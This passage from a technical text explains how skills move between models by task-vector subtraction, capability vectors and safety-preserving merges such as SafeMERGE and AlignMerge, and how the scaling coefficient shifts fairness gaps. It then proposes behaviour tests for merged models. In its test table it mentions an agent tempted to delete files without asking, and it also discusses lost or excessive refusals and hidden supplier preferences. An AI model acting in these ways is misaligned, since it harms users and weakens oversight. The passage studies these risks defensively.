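The damage to fluency tends to grow faster than λ. If the model is already close to the lowest loss it can reach on ordinary text, subtraction raises that loss by about ½λ²·τᵀHτ, where τ is the subtracted vector and H measures how sharply the loss curves. Doubling λ then quadruples the increase. When Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a toxicity vector from GPT-2 Large, its perplexity rose by only 0.5, to 16.9. By this approximation, doubling λ would have raised it to about 18.5.

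Subtraction assumes that a disposition lies in roughly the same direction regardless of which data produced it. The engineer also has to know what to remove, as in Chang and Shokri's repair of one biased input.

### Capability vectors from pairs of models

Instead of subtracting the unwanted part, an engineer can try to extract only the wanted part. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cap Vector*, did this for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They wanted to reuse the benefit of Spatial Forcing, a training method that improves a model's sense of three-dimensional space but needs extra computation. Their procedure has four steps:

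1. Fine-tune one copy of the pretrained model on a small set of tasks in the ordinary way, which gives θ_ordinary.
2. Fine-tune another copy on the same tasks with Spatial Forcing, which gives θ_spatial.
3. Subtract one from the other to get the capability vector, γ = θ_spatial − θ_ordinary.
4. Add it to the pretrained model, θ_new = θ₀ + αγ, where α sets its strength, and fine-tune the result on new tasks in the ordinary way.

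Both copies learn the practice tasks, so the subtraction should cancel what they learned about those tasks and leave the spatial skill. This works only if ordinary training and Spatial Forcing teach the tasks through the same parameter changes. Song and colleagues assume they do, and offer the method's success as evidence.

Further training could overwrite the added skill, so they penalise it with Σ|γᵢΔᵢ|, where Δᵢ is the new change to parameter i. If γ is (0.8, 0), a new change of (0.1, 0.5) has a penalty of only 0.08, because most of it falls on a parameter that the skill does not use. The average success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, were:

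| Training steps | Ordinary training | Spatial Forcing | Capability vector, no penalty | Capability vector, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.1% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.7% |
| 150,000 | 92.7% | 96.9% | 96.2% | 97.1% |

The skill also transferred to tasks unlike those used to extract it. A vector extracted from ten LIBERO tasks raised the success rate on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, from 6.7% to 31.8%. Applying Spatial Forcing directly to the new tasks reached 33.1%. Two outside groups tried the vector on other physical robots, and the success rate at moving four test tubes one after another rose from 36% to 53%.

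Some vectors contained more than the intended skill. One extracted from 90 LIBERO tasks raised the RoboTwin score only to 9.4%. Song and colleagues suspect that the model learned to recognise each task by its background and objects, and that this shortcut became part of the vector. Vectors from tasks with randomised backgrounds worked better. A coding agent might learn a similar shortcut if all its practice repositories came from one company, and a model given its capability vector might then favour that company's libraries.

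A donor's weakness can apparently transfer along with its skill. With a different pretrained model, π0.5, a capability vector raised the average success rate on RoboTwin from 15.1% to 23.5%, but success at passing a block from one hand to the other fell from 44% to 0% across 100 attempts. The model trained directly with Spatial Forcing also scored 0% on this task, so the weakness probably came from that method.

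Song and colleagues measured only task success, but their subtraction suggests a way to transfer a skill without the preferences. If both copies acquire the same preference from their shared data, subtracting one copy from the other removes it. Suppose ordinary training changes a preference by 0.3, and training with the extra objective changes it by 0.4. The capability vector then contains only the difference, 0.1. But if the preference comes entirely from the extra objective, all of it stays in the vector.

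Horoi and colleagues transferred reasoning using the same kind of subtraction between two related models, but the transfer made the receiver much worse at following instructions. So a difference between two models that doesn't carry a given trait can still damage a trait the receiver already had.

### Protecting the receiver's safety training

SafeMERGE, which Djuhera and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent that damage by restoring the layers where a new skill seems to have disturbed a model's safety training. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, describe it as a selective merge between the fine-tuned model and a safe reference model. In outline, it compares the two models' updates in each layer by their cosine similarity:

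cos = (u·s) / (‖u‖‖s‖)

Here u is the fine-tuned model's update and s is the safe model's. Layers where the cosine between u and s is below a threshold revert towards the safe model, and the others keep their new weights. Suppose s is (0.8, 0.6) in each of two layers and the threshold is 0.5. A layer with an update of (0.4, 0.3) has a cosine of 1 and keeps its new weights, while a layer with an update of (−0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0 and reverts towards the safe model.

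According to Roy and colleagues, SafeMERGE consistently reduced harmful outputs from versions of Llama-2 and Qwen with a negligible loss of usefulness. The method assumes that the damage to safety is concentrated in certain layers, and that the direction of an update shows which ones. The second assumption is doubtful because a cosine of 0 means that two updates are unrelated, not that they conflict, so the reverted layer in the example might contain harmless knowledge of code. The result depends heavily on the threshold, and no threshold works well for a layer that holds both the skill and the harm.

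Roy and colleagues object that SafeMERGE relies on a local rule and gives no guarantee about later merges. Their own method, AlignMerge, constrains directions within the parameters instead of whole layers. It starts from an aligned model θ_aligned and looks for the change δ that minimises

Σ λₖ‖δ − Δₖ‖²_G + λ_align‖P_A δ‖²_F + λ_budget·[max(0, A_min − A(θ_aligned + δ))]²

The first term keeps the merge close to the specialised models. Δₖ is the difference between specialist k and the aligned model, and the matrix G weights each direction by how strongly the model's outputs respond to it. The second term penalises any change in directions critical to alignment, which P_A selects and F weights by their sensitivity. The third term adds a penalty if an alignment score, A, falls below a chosen minimum.

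On its own, the first term gives an ordinary weighted average of the specialists' changes, whatever G is, so the protection comes entirely from the other two. Take a model with two directions whose sensitivities are 9 and 1, as in an illustration by Roy and colleagues, and let only the first be critical to alignment. A single specialist asks for a change of (1, 1). With λ_align = 4, the same sensitivities in both terms and no budget penalty, the method minimises

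9(x − 1)² + 36x² + (y − 1)²

The solution is x = 0.2 and y = 1, so the merge keeps a fifth of the change in the critical direction and all of the change in the other.

The budget allows the score to drop somewhat before any penalty applies. If the aligned model scores 0.80 and the minimum is 90% of that, or 0.72, a merge that scores 0.75 incurs no penalty. A merge that scores 0.60 falls short by 0.12, which adds a penalty of 0.0144·λ_budget. A large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh this penalty, so the minimum is not a strict limit.

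Roy and colleagues tested AlignMerge on five model families, including Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2. They report that its merged models were better aligned than those made with TIES or SafeMERGE, and matched or beat the best specialist on instruction following, reasoning and helpfulness. When they removed the second term, the merged model moved much further in the critical directions. When they removed the third, it still moved little in those directions, but its alignment score often fell below the minimum.

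Part of this evidence is circular, because AlignMerge optimises the same alignment score that Roy and colleagues use to evaluate it. The score measures how cleanly a model's internal activity separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. The toxicity tests and the ratings by a judge model are more informative, because AlignMerge does not optimise those directly.

AlignMerge assumes that alignment depends on a small number of directions. Roy and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that safety fine-tuning makes a small, structured change to the weights that diverts unsafe prompts towards refusal and barely affects ordinary ones. They acknowledge that an adversarial prompt could exploit blind spots in this kind of filter. The assumption also fits refusals better than values such as benevolence or power, which Han and colleagues found to be spread across many layers.

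Both methods protect values the receiver already has, but neither is designed to detect a new preference that arrives with the skill. If the specialist in the example prefers one supplier, and that preference lies in the second direction, AlignMerge copies it at full strength.

### The scaling coefficient and group disparities

How strongly a task vector is applied can change which groups a model treats worse. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues trained models to detect hate speech in 6,898 short texts, labelled by the gender or race of the people they concerned. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-2-7B on each subgroup's texts, added up the task vectors, and multiplied the sum by a single coefficient λ. They compared the result with full fine-tuning and with a LoRA adapter, both trained on all the subgroups together.

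On the gender data, accuracy peaked at about λ = 0.2, where the demographic-parity and equalized-odds gaps were relatively high. Above 0.3, accuracy stayed competitive while both gaps shrank to levels usually below those of the two other methods. An engineer who chose λ by accuracy alone could pick a less fair model without noticing.

These averages don't show the differences between subgroups. Task arithmetic was fairer than full fine-tuning for five of the seven gender subgroups and three of the eight racial ones, and no method was best for every group. Results for small groups are less certain, since the data contained only 114 texts about non-binary people, compared with 2,057 about women.

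The researchers also added one subgroup's task vector to a model that had already trained on everyone's data:

θ_new = θ_all + λ(θ_group − θ₀)

The vector for men steadily reduced both average gaps as λ grew. The vector for women raised accuracy on texts about trans women but tended to worsen the fairness measures for men. The vector for Native Americans widened the gaps while accuracy barely changed. Evidently, a vector trained to help one group can harm another, so its name doesn't reliably indicate its effect.

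Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues offer a mathematical bound to explain these patterns:

demographic-parity gap ≤ 2L·Σ|λ_g − 1|·‖τ_g‖

L limits how fast the model's scores change with its parameters, λ_g is the coefficient for group g, and τ_g is that group's task vector. The bound allows larger gaps as a coefficient moves away from 1, especially for a group with a long vector. But it assumes that the gap is zero when every coefficient equals 1, and that the coefficients add up to the number of groups. If the coefficients are all equal, they must then all be 1, so the bound as stated does not cover the experiment in which one shared λ ran from 0 to 1.

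The experiments used classification tasks with two possible answers, so they don't show how scaling affects a language model's open-ended advice. But they give a receiver good reason to measure each group separately at the λ it intends to use.

### What the receiver has to test

A receiver's developers usually can't inspect how the donor trained, and cleaning the donor's data may not have kept unwanted traits out. They have to test behaviour. For an adapter that adds the repair skill of the coding agent, the tests might be:

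| What to test | Example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The skill | Repairs in repositories that the donor never saw | The skill did not transfer, or works only on familiar code |
| Behaviours the donor was trained on | Requests for insecure code, or tasks that tempt the agent to delete files without asking | Narrow harm, which can outlast broad misalignment in a merge |
| Unrelated prompts | Questions about health, money, politics and power | Broad misalignment or an unexpected preference |
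| The receiver's earlier behaviour | Format instructions, dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous | Lost abilities, lost refusals or too many refusals |

The developers should run all of these tests on the original receiver, the donor and the combined model. Suppose the combined model recommends one supplier's library far more often than the receiver did. If the donor also favors that library, the preference probably came with the skill. If neither parent does, combining them produced the preference, and a different λ or merging method might remove it. Two safe models can combine into an unsafe one, so the developers need to test the combined model even if the donor and the receiver both pass.

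Detecting rare harmful answers takes many test prompts. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, a test of 50 independent answers will include none about 60% of the time. With 300 answers, that chance falls to about 5%. A developer who sees no harmful answers in 300 can rule out rates much above 1%, but only for prompts like those in the test.

The developers should test with both the donor's system prompt and their own, because a preference may show mainly under the prompt used in training, as it did in Nief and colleagues' student models. They should also repeat the tests after any further fine-tuning. In Song and colleagues' experiments, additional training without the penalty eroded an added skill, and it could also change an added preference.

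Passing the skill test alone is weak evidence about values, as it is when a gate admits written skills by their task scores.

### Skills that need value judgements

Some skills, such as detecting hate speech, may be inseparable from values because they consist partly of value judgements. Suppose 10% of the comments about one group are hateful and 30% of those about another. A perfect detector flags exactly those comments, so its equalized-odds gap is zero but its demographic-parity gap is 0.2. It could close the demographic-parity gap only by flagging harmless comments or letting hateful ones through. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues cite proofs that several common standards of fairness cannot all hold when such rates differ between groups. Any detector must therefore favour some standard over another, and a receiver that copies the detector also adopts that choice.

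An engineer can sometimes separate the judgement from the skill by having the donor supply probabilities and the receiver supply the costs of mistakes. Let p be the probability that a code change will break something, M the cost of missing a harmful change and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. The receiver should block the change when pM > (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed failure is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the receiver blocks any change with more than a 10% probability of failure. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The donor's ability to estimate that probability can stay the same in both cases.

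This works well for broken code, because a test can show whether a change broke something. It works less well for hate speech, because people had to decide what counts as hateful when they labelled the data. Their judgement is already part of the estimate of p, and changing the threshold can't remove it.

The objection is much weaker for preferences that a skill does not need. A model can add numbers without preferring owls, and it can repair software without favouring one company. Separating such preferences from the skill is a practical problem, and the evidence on whether it can be done is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein mostly separated a narrow skill from broad misalignment by stopping training early, but Nadaf's attempt to do so by blocking internal directions did not work.

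The coding agent's lesson lies between these cases. Every patch has a size, so the agent needs a way to decide how much code to change, but it doesn't need the donor's preference for small edits. The engineer could transfer the ability to make both local fixes and larger rewrites, and have the agent ask its user which is acceptable.
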